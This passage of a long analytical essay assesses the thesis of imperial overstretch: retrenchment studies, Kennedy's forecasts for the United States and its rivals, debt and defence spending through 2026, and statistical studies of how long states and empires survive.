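| Change in military personnel | −0.8% | +2.1% (powers not in decline) |
| Change in military spending | +2.2% | +8.4% (powers not in decline) |
| New alliance agreements | 3.6 (large declines only) | 1.75 (average great power) |

Declining powers' military spending still rose on average, only more slowly, although the summary describes them as cutting their budgets. Slower increases may be enough to lighten the burden if the economy is growing, but they are a much milder policy than "retrenchment" suggests.

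Six of the fifteen states that retrenched recovered their former rank. The three that did not retrench, which Parent and MacDonald (2011), in *The Wisdom of Retrenchment*, identify as France in the 1880s, Germany in the 1930s and Japan in the 1990s, never did. Three cases are too few to support much of a conclusion. If retrenchment made no difference and six of the eighteen states recovered at random, the chance that all six would be among the fifteen is

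$$\frac{\binom{15}{6}}{\binom{18}{6}} = \frac{5005}{18564} \approx 0.27$$

A result this favourable to retrenchment would therefore turn up by luck more than a quarter of the time.

A country's rank also depends on what happens to its rival. Parent and MacDonald count Britain in the 1900s as a recovery. But by Angus Maddison's GDP estimates, the main source for such comparisons, Germany's economy was still larger than Britain's in 1913 and became smaller only with the First World War. Britain regained its rank because Germany lost a war that also did Britain enormous damage, so the case is weak evidence that retrenchment helps a country recover.

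In *Decline or Renewal?*, a review of the book that grew out of the study, Zelikow (2019) objects to identifying decline by GDP alone. The book has sixteen cases instead of the study's eighteen, and none involves the United States or China, so it leaves out American worries in the 1970s and the Chinese disasters under Mao Zedong. Measuring by GDP also misses the alarm in Britain during the South African War. MacDonald and Parent reply that GDP is objective and that other indices do not work across all times and places. Zelikow would prefer to start from the occasions when governments debated their own decline, because they act on what they believe about it.

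His objection seems right, and the definition has a further flaw. A leader whose economy goes from five times the size of its rival's to barely larger has not declined by this measure, but a leader narrowly overtaken by a near equal has. The dates can also be odd. The contents page of MacDonald and Parent's book dates its two British cases to 1872 and 1908, before and after the years when Britain did most of its retrenching. Officials could see Germany gaining before it overtook Britain, so the moment of overtaking is the wrong place to look for their response.

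Zelikow nevertheless accepts the main argument, and expects a dataset three times as large would still support it. The Federalist's *The Case for Continuing Foreign Policy Retrenchment Post-Trump* (2019) reports that two of the book's sixteen states kept to their existing policies and one expanded, so a large majority cut back. But some of Zelikow's examples are less reassuring. China attacked India and broke with the Soviet Union during the famine of 1958–62, when its relative power was presumably falling. Russia retrenched successfully after its defeat by Japan in 1905, and its recovery frightened Germany before 1914. Retrenchment can therefore help a state and still make its neighbours more dangerous.

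MacDonald and Parent define retrenchment as any intentional reduction in the overall cost of foreign policy, from trimming a budget to abandoning an ally. Graefrath (2024), in *The false peril of great power retrenchment*, separates withdrawals by how complete they are and by whether the state also gives up its economic and diplomatic role. He argues that rivals gain only when the departing power's authority over a region collapses, and that withdrawing troops does not necessarily cause this. On this view, a high success rate for retrenchment in general is weak evidence about the riskiest kind, complete withdrawal.

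### A friendly successor

Haynes (2012), in *Decline and Devotion*, best explains why Britain could leave some regions so easily. A declining state withdraws from a region when a successor there is strong enough to keep order and sees the same countries as threats. How far the state pulls back also depends on how important the region is to it. Haynes tested the theory on cases including British naval policy before 1914 and the withdrawal from east of Suez, and restated it in a 2014 article, *Decline and Devolution*. Responding to that article in *Retrenchment and Regional Tradeoffs*, Parent has reservations about the details but calls the work real progress.

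The theory fits the Caribbean very well. The United States wanted to keep other European powers out of the region, as Britain did, and could afford a navy to do it. The theory fits Britain's withdrawal from east of Suez less well. In 1968 the American government was fighting in Vietnam and pressed Britain to stay, but Britain left because it was short of money. A state in a financial crisis may not be able to wait for a willing successor.

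A suitable successor may later become weak or hostile. Britain relied on Japan in East Asia after 1902, and Japan captured Singapore in 1942. Britain left much of the Mediterranean to the French fleet before 1914, but after France fell in 1940, it attacked French ships to keep them out of German hands. In the Persian Gulf, Iran was the strongest pro-Western state after the British left in 1971, but it had a revolution eight years later. Of these successors, only the United States stayed both strong and friendly throughout. Luck therefore helped Britain a good deal, as did its decision not to contest American power.

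After 1945, the United States tried to hand over its commitments in Europe in the same way. *Stuck Onshore* (2024) argues that it was determined to retrench but could not get its allies to replace its own forces. A weak state that starts to arm beside a powerful enemy gives that enemy a reason to attack before it finishes. West European governments understood this and resisted American plans to build up their combined strength. Britain had never faced that problem with the United States, which was already rich and was separated by an ocean from any country that might have wanted to stop it arming.

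Handing over commitments may be easier where local states are already well armed. MacDonald and Parent (2024), in *The Dynamics of US Retrenchment in the Middle East*, argue that the United States can leave more to capable states there, partly because the region's geography and weapons favour defenders. But that would hand over only one region. A global leader would find it much harder to repeat what Britain did in the 1940s, when the only state large enough to take over most of its role was an ally. If the next largest power is a rival, as it usually has been, the leader can still cut marginal commitments and share the rest among several allies, but each ally will have its own reasons to free ride.

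## The American decline debate and how its forecasts fared

By the late 1940s the United States had taken over much of Britain's role in the world. In 1987 Kennedy asked whether it too would have to retrench. His forecasts for the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan test his thesis more fairly than his historical cases do, because he already knew that Habsburg Spain and the British Empire had declined when he wrote about them.

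### What Kennedy expected

Nau (2001), in *Why 'The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers' was wrong*, quotes Kennedy's central forecast, which held that the world's productive balance was already tilting away from the Soviet Union, the United States and the European Economic Community (the forerunner of the European Union) and towards Japan and China. Kennedy warned that the arms race was overstretching both superpowers. He expected Western Europe to lose ground unless it united, which he considered unlikely.

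He gave one figure precise enough to check, suggesting that the United States' size, population and resources should give it perhaps 16 or 18 percent of the world's wealth and power. In his account, favourable circumstances had raised its share to 40 percent or more by 1945, and it was now falling back towards its natural level.

Kennedy hedged most of his forecasts. According to War on the Rocks, he added the 38-page section on the United States at his publisher's request, and in it he warned that familiar pressures would erode the American position if governments managed them badly. He wrote that the Soviet Union was not close to collapse, though he doubted that it would accept imperial decline gracefully. He also gave no dates. When Nau invited him to respond in 2001, Kennedy declined and suggested judging the predictions after another decade or so. A forecast without a date can always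 be defended as early rather than wrong, so it makes sense to assess these at several points in time.

### The replies

Scholars had been arguing about American decline since the early 1970s, when, as Cox recounts, the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates collapsed and the United States was losing in Vietnam. In 1985 the political scientist Bruce Russett objected that the pessimists confused a country's power base with its control over outcomes. The American share of world output had fallen far since 1945, but trade was still fairly open, Western Europe and Japan were still allied democracies, and the great powers had not fought each other. Those outcomes were most of what Washington had wanted. Russett also thought the United States had kept many of the benefits for itself, so free riding by other countries had hurt it less than people assumed.

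Susan Strange, a British political economist, called America's lost hegemony a myth in a 1987 article. She argued that the strongest kind of power is the ability to set the terms on which others act in security, production, finance and knowledge. For example, a factory in Brazil adds to Brazilian output, but if an American company owns it, its managers answer to an American head office. In her view, the United States had made the world economy unstable by using its power badly, not by losing it.

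Russett and Strange were right that a share of output is only a rough guide to power. But their alternative, control over outcomes, is much harder to test, because no one keeps a yearly series for it and it is easy to pick outcomes that suit the argument. A pessimist in 1985, for example, could have cited Vietnam and the price of oil as evidence of decline.

After Kennedy's book came out, the debate turned to deficits. In *The U.S.: Decline or Renewal?*, Huntington (1988) counted 1988 as the peak of the fifth wave of "declinism" since the 1950s, and attributed the book's success partly to the budget and trade deficits and the stock market crash of October 1987. He thought the deficits came from recent policies that voters could reverse, and that excessive consumption threatened American strength more than military spending did. Hayward, reviewing the book in *Reason*, similarly objected that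 Kennedy treated defence as a drain on the economy but ignored the far larger sums spent on welfare. Reagan's record gives some support to both sides. Cox reports that the national debt rose from $997 billion to $2.85 trillion, and blames unfunded tax cuts for a large part of the increase and higher defence spending for much of the rest.

Huntington also credited the declinists with helping to prevent the decline they predicted, because their warnings made Americans correct their mistakes. This may be true, but it means that when a predicted decline doesn't happen, it can be hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong or the warning worked.

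In *Bound to Lead* (1990), the political scientist Joseph Nye argued that the Second World War had distorted the starting point for measuring American decline. The American share of world output fell quickly while Europe and Japan rebuilt, then levelled off from about the mid-1970s. Extending the trend from 1945 to 1975 therefore produced a forecast of further steep decline, which trends starting in the 1930s or the 1970s did not support. Kennedy had implied much the same in his remark about a natural share, so he and Nye disagreed mainly about whether the fall was over.

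Nye's other argument was about soft power, his term for the ability to get others to want what you want by attracting them instead of paying or threatening them. If it works, it should lower a hegemon's protection costs, since countries that already share its aims need less policing. Nau made a similar point using the share of states that were democracies, which rose from about 20 percent in 1940 to 45 percent in 1990. He concluded that a smaller American share of world output mattered less when most of the other rich countries were no longer potential enemies. Rostow had given Kennedy much the same answer in 1988.

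Nau's main criticism was that Kennedy treated growth as something that happens to countries. Nau thought governments largely create it through domestic reform, and gave Reagan's deregulation and lower inflation as examples. American GDP grew by an average of 4.3 percent a year from 1983 to 1989, while defence spending was high. The average is high partly because the period begins just after a severe recession. Still, the economy does not appear to have been badly strained by its military commitments.

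### The scorecard

Comparing countries' output requires a choice of prices. Market exchange rates show what a country can buy abroad. Purchasing-power parity (PPP) corrects for differences in local prices, so it is a better guide to how many soldiers or roads a government can pay for at home. The output figures below use market exchange rates, except in the PPP row, and are rounded from data from the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and Angus Maddison.

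| Kennedy's forecast | Indicator | 1987 | 1991 | 2000 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States will lose ground | Share of world output, market prices | 28% | 26% | 30% | 26% |
| | Share of world output, PPP | 21% | 21% | 21% | 15% |
| Its commitments will strain it | Defence burden | 6.5% | 5% | 3% | 3.1% |
| | Federal debt held by the public, share of GDP | 40% | 44% | 34% | 100% |
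| The Soviet Union will decline | Soviet, then Russian, output relative to the US | about 50% (CIA estimate) | Dissolved | 3% | 8% |
| Japan will gain | Output relative to the US | 52% | 59% | 48% | 14% |
| China will gain | Output relative to the US | 6% | 6% | 12% | 65% |
| Western Europe will lose ground | Output of the twelve EEC members of 1987 relative to the US | 100% | 115% | 75% | 70% |

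By 2000, Kennedy's forecasts had proved right in direction for the Soviet Union, China and Western Europe, but the United States had kept its share of world output and Japan's had fallen. Twenty-five years later, those three forecasts still hold, and the one for Japan looks much worse. Whether his forecast for the United States has held depends on how output is measured. At purchasing power parity, its share has fallen slightly below the 16 to 18 percent he thought natural, but at market prices it is almost the same as in 1987.

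At market prices, the answer also depends on the starting year. The American share was about a third in 1985, when the dollar was exceptionally strong, so the figures show a clear decline since then but none since 1991. The Soviet row exaggerates Russia's fall because the CIA tried to compare what the two economies produced, rather than their output at market prices. At PPP, Russian output is now nearly a quarter of American output, though Russia has about half the Soviet Union's population.

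In 2001 Nau thought it just as possible that the United States and Europe would pull further ahead while Russia and China fell further behind. He wrote that China's growth had slowed to 3 or 4 percent, excluding unsold stock, and he doubted that any country could reach its full potential in the information age without some individualism. Since then Chinese output has risen from 12 to about 65 percent of America's without political liberalisation. China opened many of its markets, as Nau also recommended, so his economic advice has held up better than his political argument.

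### Right for the right reasons?

A correct forecast of American decline supports the overstretch thesis only if overstretch caused the decline. The American share of world output at purchasing power parity fell after 2000, not in the years when the defence burden was highest. China's share rose from about 7 percent to almost 20 over the same period, and catch-up growth explains that shift much better than American military spending does.

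Japan and Western Europe also fit the thesis poorly. Both spent a much smaller share of their income on defence than the United States did, only about 1 percent in Japan's case, yet both economies have shrunk relative to the American economy since 1991. Some of this reflects faster American population growth and a strong dollar. But if a light defence burden gave a country a large advantage, some sign of it should have appeared after thirty years.

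Kennedy's forecasts fared best on the Soviet Union. Cox quotes a Norwegian historian who found that the Soviet collapse fitted imperial overstretch "almost perfectly". Nau replied that Russia kept declining after it had given up its empire and its war in Afghanistan, so these burdens cannot have been the main problem. His argument is not decisive, because Russia was also dismantling a planned economy at the time. But the growth figures discussed earlier suggest that the defence burden caused only a small part of the Soviet slowdown. Kennedy saw that the Soviet Union was in trouble, but inefficiency at home probably mattered more than commitments abroad. The Soviet Union also gave up Eastern Europe with much less violence than he had feared.

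Kennedy has a reasonable defence for the 1990s, because his warning was conditional and the United States did roughly what he advised. Its defence burden halved between 1987 and 2000, though more because its main rival disappeared than because of prudence. The federal budget moved from a deficit of 4.5 percent of GDP in 1992 to a surplus of 2.3 percent in 2000. Lower defence spending accounted for about 1.8 points of this 6.8-point improvement, and Nau himself lists it among the causes.

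The effect of lower defence spending on growth was too small to see. If each percentage point of GDP spent on defence lowers annual growth by 0.07 points, as most of the evidence suggests, halving the burden would have raised American growth by about a quarter of a point. The economy grew more slowly from 1992 to 1999, at 3.6 percent a year, than it had under Reagan. The boom and its timing are therefore weak evidence about overstretch.

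### From Kabul to the financial crisis

After the quick American victory in Afghanistan, Kennedy revised his view in a Financial Times essay of February 2002. He had gone back to his military statistics for the past five centuries and found that no other country had ever been so far ahead. He was most astonished that the United States was managing this "on the cheap", for only 3 or 4 percent of its income. By his own definition, it was no longer overstretched.

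The Iraq war changed the argument again. In *The Power Game*, Kennedy (2008) thought the leading power's responsibilities tended to grow steadily, with President George W. Bush adding $50 billion here and $75 billion there to meet each new problem. He accepted Nye's argument that the years just after the Second World War were an artificial starting point. But he doubted that soft power was as durable as Nye believed, writing that a few years of clumsy diplomacy had made the attractive parts of American culture unattractive.

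Kennedy asked how long the United States, with less than 5 percent of the world's people and a fifth of its output, could sustain more than half of the world's defence spending, and predicted that this share would fall. It has since fallen to about a third, though by SIPRI's estimates it had been nearer two fifths than a half. The war years did not push the economy into the spiral that Gilpin described, and defence spending peaked at a little under 5 percent of GDP before falling.

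Kennedy's forecast for China fared less well. He cited Goldman Sachs projections from 2003 as showing that Chinese output would exceed American output by 2025. It has at purchasing power parity (PPP) but not at market prices, and Goldman Sachs had projected in its paper that this would happen around 2040.

The financial crisis of 2008 started another wave. *Hegemonic decline and hegemonic war revisited* describes how many observers felt they were living through a "Gilpinian moment", when the material basis of the American-led order was shifting quickly. <br>

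The American share of world output at market prices fell from 30 percent in 2000 to a low of about 21 percent in 2011, then recovered to 26 percent. The pessimists quoted in *Hegemonic decline and hegemonic war revisited* (2014) were extrapolating the decline when the share was close to its lowest point, much as Kennedy's readers had extrapolated Japan's rise in 1987. The financial crisis also began in mortgage lending, so even a lasting decline would have been poor evidence of military overstretch.

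### Gross and net resources

The political scientist Michael Beckley argued in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that these debates relied on the wrong numbers. GDP and military spending are gross measures. A populous country has to feed, police and care for its people before it can use anything abroad, and an inefficient one uses up more resources to produce the same output. What counts is what remains. Since nobody publishes net accounts, he proposed a simple substitute, GDP multiplied by GDP per head:

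$$P = Y \cdot \frac{Y}{N} = \frac{Y^2}{N}$$

where $Y$ is output and $N$ is population. Nineteenth-century China is his clearest case. Its economy was larger than Britain's for much of the period, but most of its output went on keeping a poor population alive, and it lost its wars with Britain. The index captures the idea of economic surplus much better than GDP does.

| Rival | Output relative to the US | Population relative to the US | Index relative to the US |
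|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1989, on Kennedy's figures | 68% | 50% | 92% |
| Soviet Union, late 1980s, on CIA estimates | 50% | 116% | 22% |
| China, 2025, market prices | 65% | 410% | 10% |
| China, 2025, PPP | 130% | 410% | 41% |

On this measure China is still far behind, and Beckley concludes that American dominance is much safer than the gross figures suggest. But the index puts Japan in 1989 almost level with the United States and more than four times as strong as the Soviet Union. Few military planners at the time would have agreed, because the index measures the resources a state could use rather than those it does use, and the Soviet government took a much larger share of a smaller surplus. The index would also have encouraged the mistaken forecast about Japan, since even a good measure of present strength does not predict growth.

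The choice of prices matters even more here than for GDP because the formula squares output. China's score is four times as high at PPP as at market prices. PPP is probably better for soldiers' pay and ships built at home, and market prices for imported technology, so the right figure for military purposes presumably lies between the two.

### Interest payments and defence

The latest version of the overstretch argument concerns debt. In *Ferguson's Law* (2025), the historian Niall Ferguson, who thought Britain had spent too little on its army before 1914, proposes that any great power that spends more on debt service than on defence "risks ceasing to be a great power". Governments must pay their lenders but can usually cut defence, so rising interest costs squeeze the armed forces and tempt rivals to attack. He named the rule partly after Adam Ferguson, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher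 who had warned about public borrowing.

By his figures, US spending on net interest overtook defence spending in 2024, at 3.1 percent of GDP against 3.0 percent. Between the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989, interest had averaged 1.8 percent and defence 6.4 percent. If defence keeps its recent share of discretionary spending, interest will cost nearly twice as much as defence by 2049.

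Ferguson's fear that debt will crowd out defence is almost the reverse of Kennedy's fear that defence would crowd out investment. A government can get back below Ferguson's limit by spending more on its military, which by Kennedy's reasoning could make things worse. In proportional terms, about 58 percent of the change in the American ratio of interest to defence spending since the Cold War came from a lighter defence burden rather than heavier interest payments.

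Ferguson himself provides much of the material for a critique. He calls the limit an indicator that cannot identify the forces at work, and he says a state may cross it harmlessly after a crushing victory because it no longer needs a large army. He lists earlier American crossings in 1790–1809, the 1920s and, briefly, early 1998. American power was growing in the first two periods and had no equal in the third. For decades after 1815, Britain spent roughly twice as much on its debt as on its army and navy while it was the world's leading naval power.

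The Hoover Institution's *Ferguson's Law* (2026) names Habsburg Spain among the great powers that rising debt weakened. Philip II's accounts fit poorly with its rule, which treats debt service above military spending as a sign of decline. His debt service exceeded his military spending in 1575–84, the one period in which he ran a budget surplus, but was well below it in 1585–96, when the Armada and the Dutch war were straining his finances. Ferguson acknowledges that military spending nearly always overtakes interest during a war, but this means the indicator gives no warning when a state is most likely to overstretch itself.

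His definition of debt service is also inconsistent. In one place it includes repayments of principal, but his American figures include only interest. Including principal would make those figures far larger. Ma (2026), in *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day and jumped 8%*, reports that more than $10 trillion of American debt falls due within twelve months, over ten times the defence budget, though the Treasury will replace most of it with new borrowing.

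High interest costs still do harm, because they leave a government less money for everything else, whatever it spends on defence. But the exact point at which interest costs overtake defence spending does not seem to have any special importance.

### The American budget in late 2026

The Business Times' *US posts US$1.99 trillion budget gap for 2026 on spending rise* (2026) gives the official results for the fiscal year that ended in September. Revenue was $5.4 trillion, spending $7.4 trillion and net interest a record $1.05 trillion. Interest was about 15 percent higher than defence spending, which was $917 billion according to Interfax's *Дефицит бюджета США в 2026 фингоду вырос на 12,2%* (2026). Net interest took 19 percent of federal revenue, while debt service took about half of Philip II's revenue in his last years.

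Military commitments do not explain most of this debt. In SIPRI's figures, American defence spending above its 2000 level of about 3 percent of GDP totalled roughly 20 percent of a year's GDP by 2025. Federal debt rose by 66 percent of GDP over about the same period. Even if the government borrowed all the extra military spending, that would account for less than a third of the increase, before interest and veterans' care. Fortune (2026) identifies Social Security and Medicare, the federal pension and health programmes for older people, as the main causes of the worsening outlook, which is consistent with Huntington's warning about consumption.

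Whether the debt keeps growing relative to the economy depends on a simple comparison. In percentage points of GDP, the yearly change is approximately

$$\Delta d \approx \text{deficit} - g \cdot d$$

where $d$ is the debt and $g$ is growth including inflation. Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *U.S. Ran a $2 Trillion Deficit Last Year, We Estimate* (2026) puts the deficit at 6.2 percent of GDP and the debt at 100 percent. Ma reports growth of about 6 percent including inflation, so the debt ratio is barely rising at present. If growth slows to 4 percent, it will rise by about 2.2 points a year. Stopping that by cutting defence alone would mean giving up more than three quarters of the defence budget, which is 2.8 percent of GDP.

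Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that with 3 percent real growth the country can grow its way out of its debt problem. With 2 percent inflation, the debt ratio would still rise by 1.2 points in the first year. But faster growth also reduces the deficit. If the economy grew one point faster for five years and this did not change the amount spent, spending would fall by about 1.1 points as a share of GDP, which would nearly stabilise the debt ratio. The assumption about spending is weak. Phillip Swagel, director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), points out that growth raises wages, and with them pension benefits, and tends to raise interest rates. He does not think it plausible that growth alone will stabilise the debt.

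The administration nevertheless wants to raise military spending to $1.5 trillion in fiscal 2027, nearly 50 percent above the current level. Rainey (2026) explains in *Pentagon Lowers Its Sights on $1.5 Trillion Budget Request* that the money would replace weapons used in the war with Iran and pay for a missile shield and new battleships. Officials were reportedly already working on a plan for about $1.1 trillion because some Republicans did not want to spend more on the military. The Senate's bill comes to nearly the same amount, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. President Trump replied that his request "cannot be cut!", according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'*. But the request depends on a separate $350 billion bill that appeared to have stalled.

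The larger budget would lift defence spending above interest payments, though Ma expects this to be temporary because the CBO projects interest of $2.1 trillion by 2036. At $1.1 trillion, defence spending would about equal interest. The government's plans after 2027 are also unclear. CBO's *DoD's 2026 Budget Request and Plan for Funding* (2026) notes that the Pentagon did not publish its usual five-year plan, so the CBO had to make its long-term cost projections without one.

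The strongest case for American overstretch today may rest on the Iran war's effect on borrowing costs. Ma reports that oil prices and bond yields rose sharply after the war began. The yield on ten-year government bonds is above 5 percent, while the CBO had forecast 4.1 percent for this year. If yields stay about a percentage point above the forecasts, the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget expects interest payments to reach $2.8 trillion, or 5.9 percent of GDP, apparently by 2036. That is about 1.4 percent of GDP more than the CBO projected, or half of current defence spending. A war could therefore do lasting economic damage that does not appear in its budget. But large deficits and inflation also push yields up, and no one has yet separated their effects from the war's.

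Scholars still disagree about American decline. The historian Alfred McCoy sees the Iran war as the kind of small military disaster that has hastened the end of earlier empires. Ferguson puts more weight on debt, and advocates of restraint such as Barry Posen have long wanted the United States to give up some of its alliances. Beckley, by contrast, argues that China and Russia cannot control even their own regions. Stephen Brooks, John Ikenberry and William Wohlforth argued in 2013 that American commitments cost too little to cause decline. The defence burden has since fallen, which supports their argument, but the debt has grown by about 30 percent of GDP. The United States now borrows at 5 percent and has less room for an expensive mistake than it had in 2013.

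## Is overstretch a general law?

Spain, Britain and the Soviet Union can illustrate how overstretch might work, but skeptics can cite counterexamples. A general law should also be visible across states as a whole. If the cost of maintaining a state's position tends to grow faster than its income, as Gilpin assumed, old states should be more likely to fall in any given year than young ones.

The test does not match the theory perfectly because Gilpin wrote about dominance, which a state can lose and still survive, as Spain and Britain did. But historians can give rough start and end dates for hundreds of states, most of which left no usable budgets.

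### Measuring the risk of collapse

The hazard rate is the risk that a state will end in a given period, if it has lasted until then. Suppose 1,000 states form at the same time. In one scenario their risk stays at 30 percent a century, and in the other it rises.

| Century | Constant risk: states left at start | States that end | Rising risk: states left at start | States that end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
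| First | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 1,000 | 150 (15%) |
| Second | 700 | 210 (30%) | 850 | 255 (30%) |
| Third | 490 | 147 (30%) | 595 | 268 (45%) |

If the risk of collapse is constant, fewer states collapse in each successive century only because fewer are left. Someone who only counted collapses by age would wrongly conclude that older states are safer.

If the yearly risk is always $\lambda$, the share of states that reach age $t$ is

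$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

and the average lifetime is $1/\lambda$. A state that has already lasted 300 years can then expect as many further years as a new one.

### Two conflicting results

Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found that the risk of an empire ending was about the same at any age, based on 41 empires that existed between 3000 BC and AD 600. His dates come from a series of articles that began with Taagepera (1978), *Size and Duration of Empires*. The average lifetime was about 220 years, which implies a risk of roughly 37 percent a century. If that is right, age by itself does not weaken empires.

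Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, used a larger sample and found instead that a state's risk of ending rose steeply over about its first two centuries and then levelled off. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), they used 324 states that ended between 2000 BC and AD 1800, taken from a new dataset called MOROS, and checked the result against 291 polities in the Seshat historical database. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) compares this pattern with human ageing, in which the risk of dying doubles every six or seven years.

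The most recent large study, Ciliberti's *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (2025), supports Arbesman's conclusion. It covers 168 empires with an average lifetime of 298 years. Given that average, constant risk implies a median lifetime of 207 years, and the actual median was 210. Constant risk also implies a standard deviation equal to the average, and the actual standard deviation was 310 years. This second match depends on two empires that lasted around 2,000 years each. Without them, the standard deviation would fall to about 250 years and the average to 277. A standard deviation below the average is what we would expect if risk rose with an empire's age, although removing the longest lifetimes always produces some of that gap.

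### What could reconcile them

Sample size may explain Arbesman's finding of constant risk, but it is less likely to explain Ciliberti's. Ciliberti used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed survival curve and the fitted one. With 168 lifetimes, the test rejects constant risk only if that gap reaches roughly 10 percentage points. If the risk doubled over the first two centuries and then stayed level, the gap would be about 7 points, and the test would probably miss it. If the risk started near zero, the gap would be about 17 points, which the test should detect. With Arbesman's 41 empires, the same test would need a gap of about 21 points, so even a rise from near zero could go undetected.

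The studies also disagree about what counts as the end of a state. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, Kemp (2024) explains that an ending may be a full collapse, a change of political form such as Rome's move from republic to empire, or a coup that installs a new Chinese dynasty. Ciliberti's data also list each Chinese dynasty separately, but treat Rome and Byzantium as long, unbroken entities. When it was unclear where one state stopped and another began, Taagepera favored the larger or more durable one.

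The choice of states affects both the longest and the shortest lifespans in a sample. MOROS leaves out Elam and Venice, two of the five longest-lived entities in Ciliberti's data, because their statehood or their dates were too uncertain. It also requires institutions that could function without a charismatic ruler, which probably excludes some states that ended when their founders died. Three of Ciliberti's four shortest-lived empires, including the Third Reich, existed after 1800, too late for Scheffer and colleagues' sample. Leaving out short-lived states makes young states look less likely to end than they were.

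Start dates can have the same effect. Suppose historians notice a kingdom only because it became powerful a century after its foundation, but they date it from the foundation. It had to survive that first century to enter the dataset, so the data make the early years of such kingdoms look safer than they were. Nobody appears to have measured how much of the rise in risk this explains.

Gilpin could still be right despite the levelling off if, for example, half of all states are fragile, half are robust, and the risk to both kinds rises steadily.

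| Century | Risk to a fragile state | Risk to a robust state | Risk among all surviving states |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Second | 45% | 15% | 28% |
| Third | 60% | 20% | 33% |
| Fourth | 75% | 25% | 35% |
| Fifth | 90% | 30% | 35% |

The overall risk stops rising because most of the fragile states have already gone, even though every surviving state is still becoming more vulnerable. All three studies find a flat hazard rate beyond the age of two centuries, which is therefore consistent with rising costs but isn't evidence for them.

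Even the early rise is little evidence for overstretch in particular. Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental degradation, increasing complexity, growing inequality and extractive institutions as possible causes. Increasing complexity resembles the cause Tainter proposes, but a state with no foreign commitments could suffer from all four.

### Do large empires die younger?

Taagepera asked in 1978 whether overstretch is a general law. He compared empires by area rather than power because he thought ratings of past power would be guesswork. He measured the areas on historical maps and expected errors of about 10 percent. The Mongol and British empires, which were huge but brief, fit the idea of such a law, while Rome and Han China, which lasted for centuries at a fairly stable size, count against it.

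Over the long run, greater size does not seem to have shortened empires' lives. The leading empire of 3000 BC covered about 0.1 million square miles, and the Mongol, British and Russian empires each passed 8 million. If every doubling in size had cut lifetimes by 10 percent, this eightyfold growth would have roughly halved them, but the leading empires did not become shorter-lived in this way. But rulers also got better at governing at a distance, which may have offset a real disadvantage of size. Taagepera links the jumps in size around 600 BC and AD 1600 to better delegation of power and faster communication.

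A fair test would compare large and small states of the same era and age. Age matters because states that survive longer have more time to expand, which makes large size seem better for survival than it is. The data also need more checking. Taagepera lists the Median empire of 600 BC as the largest in the world, at 3 million square kilometres. Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera’s Lists of Largest Empires* (2020) objects to the claim that the empire reached the Indus, which the blogger had not seen anywhere else in five years of reading about ancient Persia.

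A state's size may affect how it ends more than when it ends. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer simulation in which rivals annexed about 70 percent of all states, but the largest empires all fell to internal crises because few neighbours were strong enough to invade them. These crises arose because growing populations left too few positions for the elite, not because distant frontiers cost too much to hold, so the model offers little support for overstretch.

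Ciliberti found that empires lasting less than three centuries usually grew to about one and a half times their starting size and stayed there until they ended. Longer-lived empires shrank during the last fifth of their lives but were still close to their average size at the end. He measured size crudely, by counting the modern countries an empire covered. Still, it is evidently hard to predict an empire's collapse from its territory. This is compatible with overstretch, since an empire can become unprofitable without losing a province, but it is equally compatible with an invasion or a drought. *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) presents a model in which discontented factions can bring about a sudden collapse, and a state is least stable when its leaders are most powerful. Lawson and Oak had no precise data to test the model on.

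### A proposed law of rise and fall

Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, claim to have found a common pattern in fourteen empires. They extend the logistic curve so that it can turn downwards:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r x\left(1 - e^{\alpha(t - t_{max})}\right)$$

Here $x$ is territory, $r$ sets the pace of expansion, $t_{max}$ is the date of the peak, and $\alpha$ is the rate at which the burden of administration and coordination grows. The empire shrinks once this burden outweighs the gains.

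This is Tainter's argument in mathematical form, but the good fit is weak evidence for it. With a positive $\alpha$, the equation can produce only a single rise followed by a fall, so it cannot show that decline is inevitable. The burden also grows at very different rates. It doubles about once a month in the fit for Imperial Japan, but grows by less than a fifth in more than three centuries in the fit for the Islamic Caliphate, which hardly counts as accelerating. Because the equation's main constant varies by a factor of 15,000, a ruler could not use it to predict when trouble will come.

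The independent evidence for the burden is mixed. Britain's Colonial Service grew from about 1,000 overseas officers in 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954, or 5 to 7 percent a year, close to the fitted rate of 7 percent. But for Nazi Germany, Roman and colleagues measure the burden by the square root of GDP, so a growing economy counts as a growing burden. They also smooth out Portugal's loss of 90 percent of its territory between 1820 and 1822 because they consider it implausibly abrupt, but Brazil did become independent in 1822.

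### Can the thesis be proved wrong?

Roman and colleagues' study also shows how selecting cases can make a pattern look like a law. They leave out Rome, Byzantium and the Ottomans because these empires do not meet the model's premises, such as a consistent set of institutions and early expansion in which new land was treated as needing few resources to absorb. Limiting a theory's scope is legitimate if the limits are set in advance and applied to every case. But readers who see only the empires that fit will overestimate how general the pattern is.

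Books about decline have the same weakness, because they concentrate on famous collapses. Suppose that 20 of 25 fallen empires had heavy commitments, but so did 60 of 75 surviving states. The rate would be 80 percent in both groups, so heavy commitments would not distinguish the states that fell from those that lasted. Defenders can rightly reply that detailed cases such as Philip II's finances reveal mechanisms that a count would miss, but a mechanism that operates in one state may be rare or weak elsewhere. The survival datasets do include states that lasted, but they do not record what those states had promised to defend.

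Critics can also say that historians diagnose overstretch only after a power has fallen. Some contemporaries did predict it, as Chamberlain did with Britain and Kennedy with the Soviet Union, but these cases answer the objection only if one also counts the warnings that did not come true, including several waves of them about the United States.

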